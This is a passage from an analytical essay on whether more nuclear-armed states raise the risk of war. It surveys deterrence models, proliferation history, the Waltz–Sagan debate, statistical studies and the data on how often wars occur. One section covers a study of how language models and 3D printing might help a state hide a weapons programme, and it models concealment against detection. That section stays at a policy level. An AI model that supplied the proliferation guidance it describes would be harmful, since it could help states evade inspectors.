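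An empty core means that alliances could keep shifting, and states that expected to lose a partner might well act rashly, but it doesn't show that anybody will attack. The people dividing $100 may never come to blows, and groups of states can stay together out of habit or because switching is difficult. Bossert and colleagues also found that universal restraint belongs to the core in simultaneous truels, even though the players are much keener to shoot than governments are. Whether the core is empty depends on the gains the model assigns to coalitions, so "mathematically impossible" holds only under the model's assumptions.

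Other writers claim, more cautiously, that a third power makes deterrence harder to predict. Payne (2022), in *Multilateral Deterrence*, argues that nobody knows all the factors deterrence depends on, and that each new participant multiplies these uncertainties. NSI's *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, a report requested by US Strategic Command, calls the existing theory on facing two nuclear rivals of similar strength "very thin". That seems a fair reason to distrust confident results in either direction.

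### One defender and two challengers

In a more detailed model, a second rival usually makes little difference. *Two Against One* (Zagare, 2024) considers a defender of the status quo and two challengers who make their own decisions. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) sets out an earlier version and explains why only some situations need a new theory. If the two challengers have separate disputes with the defender, whatever deters the more difficult one should deter the other. If they act as a single alliance, two-player theory applies. A new theory is needed when one challenger is an opportunist who joins in only after the other has upset the status quo.

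In the game, the first challenger either makes a demand or does nothing. If it makes a demand, the defender either complies or defies it. If the defender defies it, the challenger either backs down or presses on. The second challenger then decides whether to make its own demand. The players' preferences define four types of defender and three types of each challenger, so there are 36 combinations.

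When everyone knows everyone else's type, a defender who would rather fight than give in to the first challenger deters both challengers, whatever their types. A first challenger unwilling to press on never makes a demand. Deterrence fails when the defender would rather give in and the first challenger is either determined, or cautious but expecting the second to join the fight. The status quo holds in 26 of the 36 combinations of types, and the second challenger's type makes a significant difference in only four.

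Those counts are not probabilities, since some combinations may be far more common than others. When players are unsure of one another's types, the second challenger matters most if the defender and the first challenger both have intermediate credibility. Zagare also expects a dangerous period around the time a rising first challenger reaches parity with the defender. He advises concentrating on preventing a challenge by the main opponent.

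Zagare also finds that once conflict is harmful enough, making it more harmful does not further deter a hesitant challenger. This counts against answering each new rival with a larger arsenal. But he assumes that every deterrent threat would hurt its target if carried out. His model therefore cannot show what would happen if two challengers could jointly destroy the defender's forces, the case in which a third nuclear power would weaken deterrence most.

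### Can secure forces deter any number of rivals?

The case for optimism is that a state with second-strike capability doesn't need to match its rivals' arsenals. If each rival decides independently whether to attack, the same 100 surviving warheads can deter two rivals or ten, because each must expect to be hit with them if it attacks. The state needs more warheads only if several rivals might attack together, or if it must keep some in reserve to deter rivals that didn't attack.

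A third power may even add a restraint. If the United States used up much of its arsenal attacking Russia, it would be weaker against China, which would have fired nothing. Three perfect shots in a duel hold fire for the same reason, but nuclear powers also fear retaliation. Less comfortingly, China would have less to fear from a war between the United States and Russia than either of them would, provided the war stayed between them.

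China's history offers some support for the optimistic view. In 2020 China had just over 200 warheads while the United States and Russia had thousands, and neither attacked it. This is weak evidence, because they may not have wanted to attack anyway. China has since expanded its arsenal, which suggests that its leaders don't think a small force is enough, though they could want a larger one for prestige or coercion.

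Whether the argument applies today depends on whether all three forces would survive a first strike. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* judges that Russia and China both have secure second-strike forces, while North Korea's arsenal is very small and highly vulnerable. According to The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one*, Chinese submarines are now thought to patrol almost continuously with nuclear-capable missiles. NDTV reports that China has 72 submarine-launched warheads and 509 land-based ones, so most of its arsenal still depends on missiles that an attacker might find.

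The three arsenals therefore seem secure enough that Cioffi-Revilla's claim looks too pessimistic for now, but this could change. Better submarine tracking or close military cooperation between two of the three powers would make the silo calculation more relevant. US strategy also matters. If the United States only wants to be able to retaliate, China's new silos need not change US requirements much. If it wants to limit damage by destroying enemy missiles before they launch, every new silo is another target, and the number of weapons it needs grows with its rivals' combined forces. Russia and China would then have reason to build more in response.

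A state can also avoid losing the missiles in its silos by firing them before an attack arrives. The New Indian Express reports that China is investing in early-warning satellites that can reportedly detect a missile launch within 90 seconds, along with other systems for launching on warning. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are already on high alert on ballistic missiles. Launching on warning makes a first strike less attractive, since the attacker might hit only empty silos. But it also allows a false alarm to start a nuclear war, and a state watching two rivals has more launches it could misread than a state watching one.

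## The spread of nuclear weapons from one state to nine

A third large arsenal complicates deterrence, but analysts in the 1950s feared dozens of smaller ones. In 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and American officials called the question of who would come next the "fourth country problem". After France tested a bomb in February 1960, this became the "Nth country problem", because nobody could foresee how many more states would follow. Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser (1960) wrote the technical report for the pamphlet *The Nth country problem and arms control*. Technical surveys of the period listed twelve states, including France, that could soon start a successful weapons programme, eight more that could follow shortly, and at least another six that could do so within a decade.

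The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects the secret forecasts that US intelligence made in these years. In June 1957, analysts thought it nearly certain that more countries would get the bomb within a decade. They gave Japan an even chance and thought Sweden likely to succeed, but didn't know that France had already made the basic decisions. They doubted then that new nuclear states would make general war much more likely over the next ten years, but a year later they thought that most would, because local conflicts could expand.

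In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

Six states had nuclear weapons in 1970, counting Israel, and seven had them in 1975, counting India, which had tested one device. Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, which brought the number to nine, and no other state has acquired them since. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

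Kennedy was answering a question about a nuclear test ban, and he said all this might happen "unless we are successful". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed a partial ban that summer, so his forecast wasn't simply wrong. But the number of states able to build a bomb was a poor guide to how many would build one. In June 1963, before the ban was agreed, US analysts concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years, although more countries would be able to build them.

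### Why so few states built one

Cost only partly explains why more states did not build nuclear weapons. Analysts in 1963 estimated that a minimal programme, able to make two plutonium bombs a year, would cost between $140 million and $180 million, or a little under $1 billion in 2005 prices. Sweden, Japan and West Germany could all have paid that. Modern missiles and aircraft to deliver the bombs would have cost far more, which may have put off governments whose main enemy was the Soviet Union.

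Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, look instead at the threat a state faces, its strength relative to its enemies, and the protection it gets from allies. They argue that a state builds the bomb only if it faces a grave threat that no ally reliably protects it from, and only if its enemies can't stop it by force without unacceptable harm to themselves.

American protection removed the motive to acquire nuclear weapons for many of the states most likely to build them. According to The National Interest's *Rethinking N+1*, Wohlstetter argued in 1961 that the US nuclear umbrella would meet the security needs of NATO members tempted to build their own weapons. Washington also considered sharing control of some weapons with its allies. Miller (2015) argues that China's first test, in October 1964, ended official enthusiasm for sharing. Policymakers feared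 that one new nuclear state would lead to another and no longer believed they could confine the spread to friendly states, so they opposed it everywhere.

A US government committee reported in January 1965 that the world was fast approaching a point of no return. The Council for a Livable World credits this report with laying the basis for American leadership on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, every member except the five that had tested by then promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear plants. The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because a state that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing. It did give neighbouring states some assurance about each other, which matters if fear of a neighbour's bomb is the main reason to want one. But it didn't stop Iraq from running a secret programme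 while a member, or North Korea from leaving.

A state that tries to build nuclear weapons can expect coercion. Betts (2025) notes that building a deployable force takes time, which gives a local enemy a reason to attack before the force is ready, and that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty brings sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The United States also invaded Iraq in 2003, partly over a weapons programme that no longer existed. Efforts to limit the number of nuclear states have caused some wars, so the risk from a tenth nuclear state should be weighed against the risk of stopping it.

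Several governments have talked openly about becoming the tenth nuclear state. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did. South Korea's president raised the possibility of a national arsenal in January 2023, and in March 2025 Poland's prime minister told parliament that his country should consider options that included nuclear weapons. Betts thinks a dilemma NATO faced in the 1950s has returned with a new cold war. South Korea and Poland both rely on the same American promise to defend them, as do Japan and Germany, so their decisions are not independent. If they stopped believing that promise, the number of nuclear states might jump instead of rising by one every decade or two.

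### Pairs in which only one side is armed

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, argued that the danger first rises with the number of nuclear states and then falls. They assume that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, whereas two nuclear states will hold back for fear of retaliation. If k out of N states have the bomb, the number of pairs with exactly one armed member is

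k(N − k).

For ten states, the pairs divide as follows:

| Armed states | Pairs with one side armed | Pairs with both armed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 45 |

On these assumptions, the risk is greatest when half the states are armed and disappears when all of them are. Arming a state threatened by a nuclear rival could then be safer than leaving it unarmed, although it would also give that state a nuclear advantage over every unarmed neighbour.

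The happy ending depends on the risk between two armed states being almost exactly zero. If such a pair were a fifth as likely to have a nuclear war as a mixed pair, the 45 pairs in the last row would carry as much risk as the nine in the first. In general, universal armament is safer than a single nuclear state only if that fraction is below 2/N. With the 193 members of the United Nations, it would have to be below about 1 per cent. (Starting from today's nine nuclear states instead of one, the limit is about 9 per cent.)

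Nine of 193 states have nuclear weapons, which makes 1,656 pairs of one armed and one unarmed state. A tenth armed state would add another 174. The number would keep growing until about 96 states were armed, when it would reach 9,312. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, so the figures greatly exaggerate the danger, but the world is still far from the point where arming more states would reduce the number of mixed pairs.

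History fits the first assumption only loosely. The United States dropped the only two nuclear bombs used in war, at a time when no other state had any. Since then, nuclear states have fought non-nuclear opponents in several wars, including those in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan, the Falklands and Ukraine, without using a nuclear weapon. The threat of nuclear retaliation by the opponent can't explain this restraint, though an opponent's nuclear ally may matter.

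### Calculated war and accidental war

Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, distinguished deliberate nuclear war from accidental nuclear war. More nuclear states could make deliberate war less likely, since an attacker would have to fear retaliation from more states. They would also mean more warheads, crews and warning systems that could fail, and fear of retaliation doesn't prevent technical faults.

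To see how the two combine, suppose the annual chance that any one of n states deliberately starts a nuclear war is 2 per cent divided by n², and that each state also has a 0.02 per cent chance of starting one by accident. The total is then roughly

2%/n + 0.02% × n.

The risk falls from 1.04 per cent with two states to 0.40 per cent with ten, then climbs to 0.58 per cent with 25. If accidents were ten times as likely, three states would be the safest number, and ten would carry a risk of 2.2 per cent. So people who agree that deterrence works can still disagree about whether another nuclear state would lower the risk, because they disagree about how likely accidents are.

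In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) proved a "cardinality theorem", which shows that predicting whether new nuclear states raise or lower the total risk of deliberate war requires measuring how much more cautious each state becomes. A tenth nuclear state, for example, would lower the total risk only if it cut each state's own chance of starting a war by more than a tenth. Few models in economics or political science can measure caution that finely, and Brito and Intriligator conclude that the formal debate deserves little confidence. They think that proliferation probably affects the chance of nuclear war mainly through accidents and other inadvertent acts.

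That criticism applies only partly to Bueno de Mesquita and Riker, who do give a figure, zero, for the risk between two armed states. But nobody can measure whether the true figure is zero or slightly higher, and the conclusion depends on the difference.

### Waltz and Sagan

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument for welcoming more nuclear states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) preferred "spread" to "proliferation" because the number of nuclear states had grown so slowly, reaching seven in 35 years. He correctly expected that pace to continue, with an occasional new nuclear state.

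Waltz was also optimistic about how new nuclear states would behave. Leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win with few losses and often misjudge the other side's strength. A leader who attacks a nuclear state doesn't need a precise estimate of its strength, because a few surviving warheads could destroy his largest cities. Waltz thought even a small force could deter an attack, since the attacker would have to be sure of finding every weapon. He saw no reason to think that leaders of poor or new states cared less about survival than American and Soviet leaders did. In the terms used earlier, he expected each actor's willingness to attack to fall quickly enough to offset the growing number of actors.

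Scott Sagan replied that a government doesn't control its nuclear weapons as a single rational person would. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* summarizes his view that the weapons belong to "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations". Military organizations follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes. Sagan thought this behavior would lead to accidents. He thought it would also make preventive war more likely while a rival was still building its first weapons, especially where military officers ran the government. And it could leave a new arsenal vulnerable, because a military service may prefer its traditional bases and equipment to the hidden or mobile forces that deterrence requires.

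His own research on American forces provides examples. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a base in California where crews had been fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles. Nobody intended the launch as a signal to Moscow, but no one who was following the crisis as a whole thought to cancel it.

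Waltz can answer that the superpowers got through all this without a nuclear war, but Sagan can reply that they were lucky and that newcomers would have less money and experience. Sagan also saw that copying the superpowers' methods could make matters worse. In *More Will Be Worse*, he warns against helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer if that would persuade them they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

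The two positions conflict in practice. Waltz's deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack. A poor state can most easily achieve this by moving them around, keeping them ready to fire and letting local commanders decide when to use them, but all three measures increase the danger of accidental or unauthorized launch. Locking warheads away separately from missiles is safer from day to day but makes the force easier to destroy. Hidden submarines ease the problem, but they are expensive and their crews need some independence.

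Sagan expected India and Pakistan to use nuclear weapons against each other eventually. They haven't done so in the 28 years since Pakistan's first tests, though they fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. An annual risk of 2 per cent would still leave a 57 per cent chance of 28 years without nuclear use, so this record doesn't yet settle whether Sagan was right.

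### Crises with a new nuclear state

*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) shows that even rational leaders would not be safe, contrary to the impression left by Sagan's disagreement with Waltz. It builds on Thomas Schelling's idea of the threat that leaves something to chance. When both sides can retaliate, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. But either can prolong a crisis that might get out of control, hoping that the other will find the danger too great and back down first.

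Powell defines a state's resolve, R, as the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. If prevailing is worth w to the state, backing down a, and a nuclear strike d, then

R = (w − a)/(w − d).

Suppose a state loses nothing if it prevails, 5 if it backs down and 100 if it suffers a nuclear strike. It will accept a risk of a strike of up to 5 per cent to avoid backing down. If its leader expects to lose power after backing down, and this raises the loss from 5 to 30, the state will accept a risk of up to 30 per cent. A small state defending its regime may therefore hold out longer than a superpower with less at stake.

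If both sides know which has more resolve, the less resolved side gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it probably has more resolve. Powell therefore doubts that the relative calm between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis is a good guide to a confrontation between the United States and a new nuclear state, or between two new ones such as India and Pakistan.

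This suggests that risk depends on the number of untested rivalries rather than the number of nuclear states. A tenth nuclear state would form nine new pairs with those already armed, and in any pair that had a serious dispute, neither side would have much experience of how far the other would go. The risk might fall as the rivals learned about each other, so nine states armed for fifty years could be safer than six that had acquired their weapons last year.

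Powell finds that a US missile defence system would make a rogue state more likely to back down, but only modestly unless the defences are very good. Unless they are extremely effective, they would also probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, and even of a warhead getting through. This could happen without Americans overrating their defences. A government that could accept a 5 per cent risk of being hit could accept a 10 per cent risk of being attacked if its defences stopped half the attacks, so it would press its demands harder and end up in more dangerous crises.

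### Statistical tests

Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, tested whether nuclear weapons make states more careful once a crisis has begun. They used the International Crisis Behavior data, which begin at the end of the First World War, to compare the severity of violence with the number of nuclear-armed participants. Crises with nuclear-armed participants were more likely to end without violence, and the likelihood of war kept falling as the number of such participants rose. The results held after they controlled for conventional strength and other factors.

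This gives Waltz some support, but the data include only disputes that had already become crises, so they can't show whether nuclear weapons cause more crises. If nuclear weapons halved the danger of each crisis but doubled the number of crises, the total risk would be the same.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) looked at pairs of states year by year, which captures both the start of disputes and their escalation. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons. When both did, war was far less likely, but lower-level conflict was not. This fits the stability–instability paradox, in which rivals feel freer to fight on a small scale because each believes the other won't let the fighting grow.

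Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, point out that the estimated effect implies that two nuclear states are about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. An estimate that large suggests a statistical problem. When a group in the data contains no wars, the standard calculation always fits slightly better with a larger protective effect, so there is no finite best estimate. The figure then reflects the lack of cases more than the strength of deterrence.

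Bell and Miller, using methods they considered more suitable for such data, found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other, and were neither more nor less likely to have smaller clashes. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, but not more war. They think the additional low-level conflict occurs because states take on wider interests after acquiring the bomb, not because the bomb shields them while they attack stronger opponents.

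A failure to find a significant effect doesn't show that there is none. Pairs of nuclear states had accumulated only about 750 pair-years by 2000, if Israel is counted as a nuclear state from 1967, India from 1974 and Pakistan from 1998, and South Africa is left out. If ordinary pairs with similar disputes fought one war per thousand pair-years, nuclear pairs would be expected to fight 0.75 wars in that time even if the weapons had no effect, with a 47 per cent chance of none. The result also depends heavily on whether Kargil counts as a war. If it does, the number of wars between nuclear states rises from zero to one, and a pacifying effect of millions to one is no longer plausible.

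All these studies measure war in general, but Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's claim is about nuclear war, for which there are even fewer data.

### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state in 1949. If the annual risk of such use had been constant at p, the chance of 77 years without it would have been (1 − p)^77. That equals 5 per cent when p is 3.8 per cent, the usual 95 per cent upper bound. The record is therefore good reason to reject an annual risk above about 4 per cent, but a risk just below that would still make nuclear war more likely than not within 18 years.

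The upper bound on risk in a world of nine nuclear states is weaker if we count only the years since 2006, because twenty years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above about 14 per cent.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, used Bayesian statistics, which combine evidence with a starting assumption called a prior. He estimated the chance of nuclear war in three ways and found the combined probability quite high, even after allowing for uncertainty. But with no nuclear wars to observe, such estimates depend heavily on the prior. If every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent starts out equally likely, 77 years without nuclear war imply a 1.3 per cent chance of one next year. Another widely used prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives about 0.6 per cent from the same history.

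Around 60 recorded incidents since 1945, such as false alarms and crises, might have led to nuclear war. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was about 55 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it was only about 5 per cent. An average risk much above 5 per cent per incident is therefore unlikely, but the true figure could still be low enough to be very safe or high enough to be rather dangerous.

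The record is even less help in deciding whether risk grows with the number of nuclear states. Suppose the total risk has always been 0.5 per cent a year, however many states were armed. The chance of no nuclear war since 1949 would be 68 per cent. Suppose instead that each pair of nuclear states carries a risk of 0.02 per cent a year. Those pairs add up to about 1,630 pair-years from 1949 to 2026, so the chance of no nuclear war would be 72 per cent. The history fits both assumptions almost equally well. But with 20 nuclear states, the total risk would be 0.5 per cent a year under the first assumption and nearly 4 per cent under the second.

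A new nuclear state with a few dozen warheads could destroy several cities, but the damage would still fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Such a state may therefore add to the risk of catastrophe mainly because it could draw one of the large powers into a war.

### Could AI help a state to hide a bomb programme?

Past nuclear programmes needed skilled scientists and large plants, which foreign governments could look for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) consider how AI might supply some of the expertise. A language model trained on open scientific literature might guide less experienced staff through designing warheads or arranging centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. With 3D printing, a state might also make parts it would otherwise have to import. Sceptics reply that complex technology and weak institutions slowed many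 earlier programmes. Allison and Herzog think general-purpose AI is different because most states will already have people who know how to use it.

AI can also help inspectors and intelligence agencies detect weapons programmes by searching satellite images, shipping records and financial data. It can't replace uranium or plutonium, whose production remains the most visible part of a programme. In that respect, AI is less help in building a nuclear weapon than in making a pathogen, where knowledge and laboratory skill account for more of the difficulty.

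Allison and Herzog represent this contest with two scores. The ability to conceal a programme starts at 20 and can grow towards a ceiling of 120. The ability to detect one starts at 50 and rises in steps, since governments usually improve it after a crisis. The chance of detecting an attempt is

0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4 × gap)),

where the gap is concealment minus detection. It is 98 per cent when detection leads by ten points, 55 per cent when the scores are equal and 12 per cent when concealment leads by ten.

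They assume 0.05 secret attempts a year. About ten technically advanced states could build a bomb but haven't, and each gets a 0.5 per cent annual chance of trying. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024, two of which began before that period. The other two make 0.06 a year. (That count can't include any programme that stayed hidden.)

In some versions, states also become more willing to try when hiding is easy, which raises the rate of attempts as much as fourfold. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt escapes detection within ten years. "Large upgrades" are three big improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6.

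| How fast concealment technology doubles at first | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and its details show why. In the fastest scenario, hiding is so easy that nearly every attempt succeeds. With 0.05 attempts a year and a minimum detection rate of 10 per cent, the figure cannot exceed 36 per cent, so 33 per cent is close to the limit. The jump to 76 per cent comes almost entirely from assuming that more states would try, for which there is no precedent.

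The 0.3 per cent figure also depends on the period the calculation covers. Large upgrades raise the detection score to 82, but in the slowest scenario concealment overtakes it after 10.3 years, just after the calculation stops. If detection didn't improve again, the same equations would give about a 19 per cent chance of an undetected attempt by year 15. The upgrades delay the problem by several years, which could be valuable, but don't solve it.

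In Allison and Herzog's formula, the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios is proportional to one minus the minimum detection rate. Raising that rate from 10 to 15 per cent would therefore reduce the number by only about 6 per cent, not by half as they write. Reducing the motive to build a bomb looks more promising in their model because it directly lowers the number of attempts. They suggest security guarantees for states that feel threatened and limits on the spread of the most helpful technology.

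Even the worst case in the table is far below what Kennedy feared. It implies an average of 1.4 undetected attempts in ten years, which is about the rate at which states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2006. That would still be a sharp change from the past twenty years, when no state acquired them.

The model leaves out states that get the bomb even though others detect their programmes. Other governments knew about North Korea's programme long before its first test and still failed to stop it. For a state with a powerful protector or a credible threat of conventional retaliation, detection may lead to little more than sanctions.

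It also treats attempts as independent, which Allison and Herzog acknowledge is unrealistic. An average of 0.4 undetected attempts in a decade means a 33 per cent chance of at least one if states decide separately. If they made attempts in groups of four, perhaps after losing faith in the same ally, the chance would be under 10 per cent, but a single occurrence would raise the number of nuclear states from nine to thirteen.

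## The number of states and the frequency of war since 1816

There are only nine nuclear states and there has been no nuclear war, so there is almost no way to measure how the risk of nuclear war depends on the number of nuclear states. Ordinary war offers much more data, because states have fought about a hundred wars with one another since 1816, while the number of states has grown more than eightfold.

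The standard source on states and wars is the Correlates of War Project, whose *State System Membership (v2024)* starts with 23 states in 1816. There are about 195 today, so the number of pairs of states has grown about 75-fold, from 253 to 18,915. The project also lists wars between states, which it defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset counted 95 of them from 1823 to 2003, about one every two years, and found that their timing was consistent with a constant rate. If the rate had been one war every two years in 1816 and had grown in proportion to the number of pairs, about 37 wars would now start each year.

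The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's data begin in 1946 and use a lower threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most in the series, up from two in 2023. The number of states didn't change in those two years, so it can't explain the increase. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) points to dormant border disputes that turned violent. Russia and Ukraine, one pair of states out of nearly 19,000, accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle deaths in the world, including those in civil wars.

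The early figures are less reliable. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, explain that before 1920 the Correlates of War list generally includes a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and formal diplomatic relations with both Britain and France. China and much of South America therefore appear late, and some of their wars are missing, such as the war of 1836–9 between Chile and a confederation of Peru and Bolivia. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* proposes looser criteria, which add 100 states that the older list leaves out altogether. Missing states distort rates per pair more than rates per state, because doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

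### Harrison and Wolf against Gleditsch and Pickering

The main evidence that conflict has grown with the number of states comes from *The Frequency of Wars*, by the economic historians Harrison and Wolf (2011). They used a third Correlates of War dataset, which grades militarized disputes from 1 (no military action) to 5 (war), and counted the pairs of countries in disputes at level 3 or above. Level 3 includes acts such as closing a border or sending ships. The count rose by about 2 per cent a year from 1870 to 2001. It averaged 7.8 pairs a year before the First World War and 45.8 from 1991 to 2001.

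The United States took part in only about a tenth of these conflicts, and excluding it from the data left the upward trend unchanged. Both small and large economies contributed to the rise. Harrison and Wolf attribute much of the rise to the break-up of empires, which increased the number of states from under 50 to over 180. They found no upward trend in the rate of conflict per pair of countries, which was lower in 2001 than in the 1870s. They don't find the per-pair result reassuring, because all the countries share one planet.

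Gleditsch and Pickering objected that most of these disputes were nothing like wars. Level 4, "use of force", includes a three-day incident in 1997 in which Canada seized four American fishing boats and released them after their captains paid a fine. Only 313 of the 1,553 disputes at that level had any recorded deaths. When Gleditsch and Pickering counted wars instead, they found a slight downward trend that was not statistically significant. The number of states made no significant difference in the same simple model, but it did when they allowed the trend to curve. Their data contain no wars between states from 2004 to 2010.

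Harrison and Wolf (2012), whose reply circulated before the criticism was published, conceded that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more accurate than "war", but denied that the disputes were trivial. More than half of those at level 4 involved military action by both sides, and some with no recorded deaths were very serious, such as Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia.

The two sides largely agree that disputes have become more common in the data and wars have not, but they disagree about whether the rise in disputes is real. Gleditsch and Pickering suspect that historians and journalists missed many minor incidents in earlier times. Harrison and Wolf answer that low-level disputes make up a larger share of the nineteenth-century data than of later data, whereas overlooked incidents would make that share smaller. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the dataset grades a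 seized fishing boat as level 4, so the obscure incidents most likely to be missing from the early record aren't confined to the lower levels. Some of the growth probably comes from better records, though nobody knows how much.

Wars also create states. The First World War broke up the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, and many of the new states later quarreled over borders. A correlation between the number of states and the number of conflicts therefore doesn't show that adding a state causes conflict. The count of wars between states can also rise without any extra violence, because a civil war becomes a war between states if the country splits in two and the halves keep fighting.

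### Choosing the denominator

Whether the world looks more or less warlike depends on how the rate of conflict is calculated. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that the number of times states used force should be divided by the number of opportunities they had to use it. Bolivia and Nepal, for example, have never fought each other, but they have had almost no opportunity to do so. He therefore used politically relevant dyads, which are pairs of states that could plausibly fight. Researchers usually include a pair if the two are neighbours or if at least one is a great power able to reach distant countries. By his measure, states' readiness to use force showed no lasting decline until the end of the Cold War, after which it dropped sharply.

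Neighbouring states are especially likely to go to war because they have something to fight about and the means to fight. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared several factors that might affect the likelihood of war between two states, including alliances, wealth, democracy and relative power, and found that a shared border mattered most between 1816 and 1965.

Harrison and Wolf's figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose there were 45 states in the first period, which gives about the thousand pairs they report, and 187 in the second. Suppose also that both periods had seven great powers, each relevant to every other state, and that each lesser power had an average of four lesser powers as neighbours. There would then be 363 relevant pairs in the first period and 1,641 in the second.

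| Disputes a year | 1870–1913 | 1991–2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.8 | 45.8 | 5.9 times as many |
| Per 100 states | 17 | 24 | up 41% |
| Per 1,000 pairs | 7.9 | 2.6 | down 67% |
| Per 1,000 relevant pairs | 21 | 28 | up 30% |

The rate of disputes has fallen by two-thirds or risen by about a third, depending on the denominator. The rates per state and per relevant pair move together because the number of relevant pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. A new state usually forms relevant pairs with only a handful of neighbours and the same few great powers, however many other states exist.

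The assumption of four neighbours is crude, especially for the age of empires. One Correlates of War Project data set counts states as neighbours through their colonies, whether by land or across up to 400 miles of sea, and by that measure Britain bordered much of the world. A larger number of relevant pairs in the early period would lower the early rate and make the increase larger.

Whether to divide the number of wars, and by what, depends on the question. A measure of whether governments have become more peaceful should divide by the number of opportunities for war. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe should use the total number of wars, because a war that kills a billion people is just as bad when many other pairs of states are at peace.

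### One war can involve a hundred pairs

Clauset's objection that pairs don't go to war independently also applies to rates per pair. Harrison and Wolf estimate that the Second World War alone contributed 155 pairs. Seven Axis countries opposed 18 others, which makes 126 pairs, and countries that changed sides added another 29. Some of these pairs, such as the United States and Finland, never attacked each other. Most of the 155 followed from a few decisions in Berlin and Tokyo.

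The disputes of the 1990s were similarly concentrated. Harrison and Wolf report 504 disputes for 1991 to 2001, but an average of 38 a year for 1992 to 2001. If both figures use the same method, about 124 disputes occurred in 1991, the year an American-led coalition of more than thirty countries fought Iraq in the Gulf War. Leaving out 1991 reduces the rise in disputes per state from 41 to 17 per cent, and the rise per relevant pair from 30 to 8 per cent.

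The conflicts of 2025 overlapped too. Israel fought both Iran and Syria, and the German broadcaster DW notes that Israel was also fighting in Gaza, in Lebanon and against the Houthis in Yemen. Pakistan was involved in two of the year's eight conflicts between states, one with India and the other, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), with Afghanistan.

Harrison and Wolf nevertheless assume independence when they calculate what one more state would do. In the decade after 1991, they put the annual chance of a dispute at 0.3 per cent for any pair that included at least one non-democracy, and at roughly zero for two democracies. A new non-democracy would form 187 pairs with the existing states, so its chance of at least one dispute in a year would be

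1 − (1 − 0.003)^187 = 43 per cent.

A new democracy would face 92 non-democracies, which gives it a 24 per cent chance of a dispute each year and a 94 per cent chance over a decade. These figures are hard to believe for Palau, a Pacific democracy of about 20,000 people that joined the United Nations in 1994. The formula treats every newcomer as average, though very few are, so it gives Palau the same chance of a dispute with Belarus as Lithuania, which borders Belarus.

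The 43 per cent also refers mostly to minor disputes. Of the dataset's 2,229 disputes at level 3 or above, 107 (about 5 per cent) were wars. If the same share of the new state's disputes were wars, its chance of a war would be roughly 3 per cent a year. That is probably too high for recent decades, because a smaller share of disputes now become wars.

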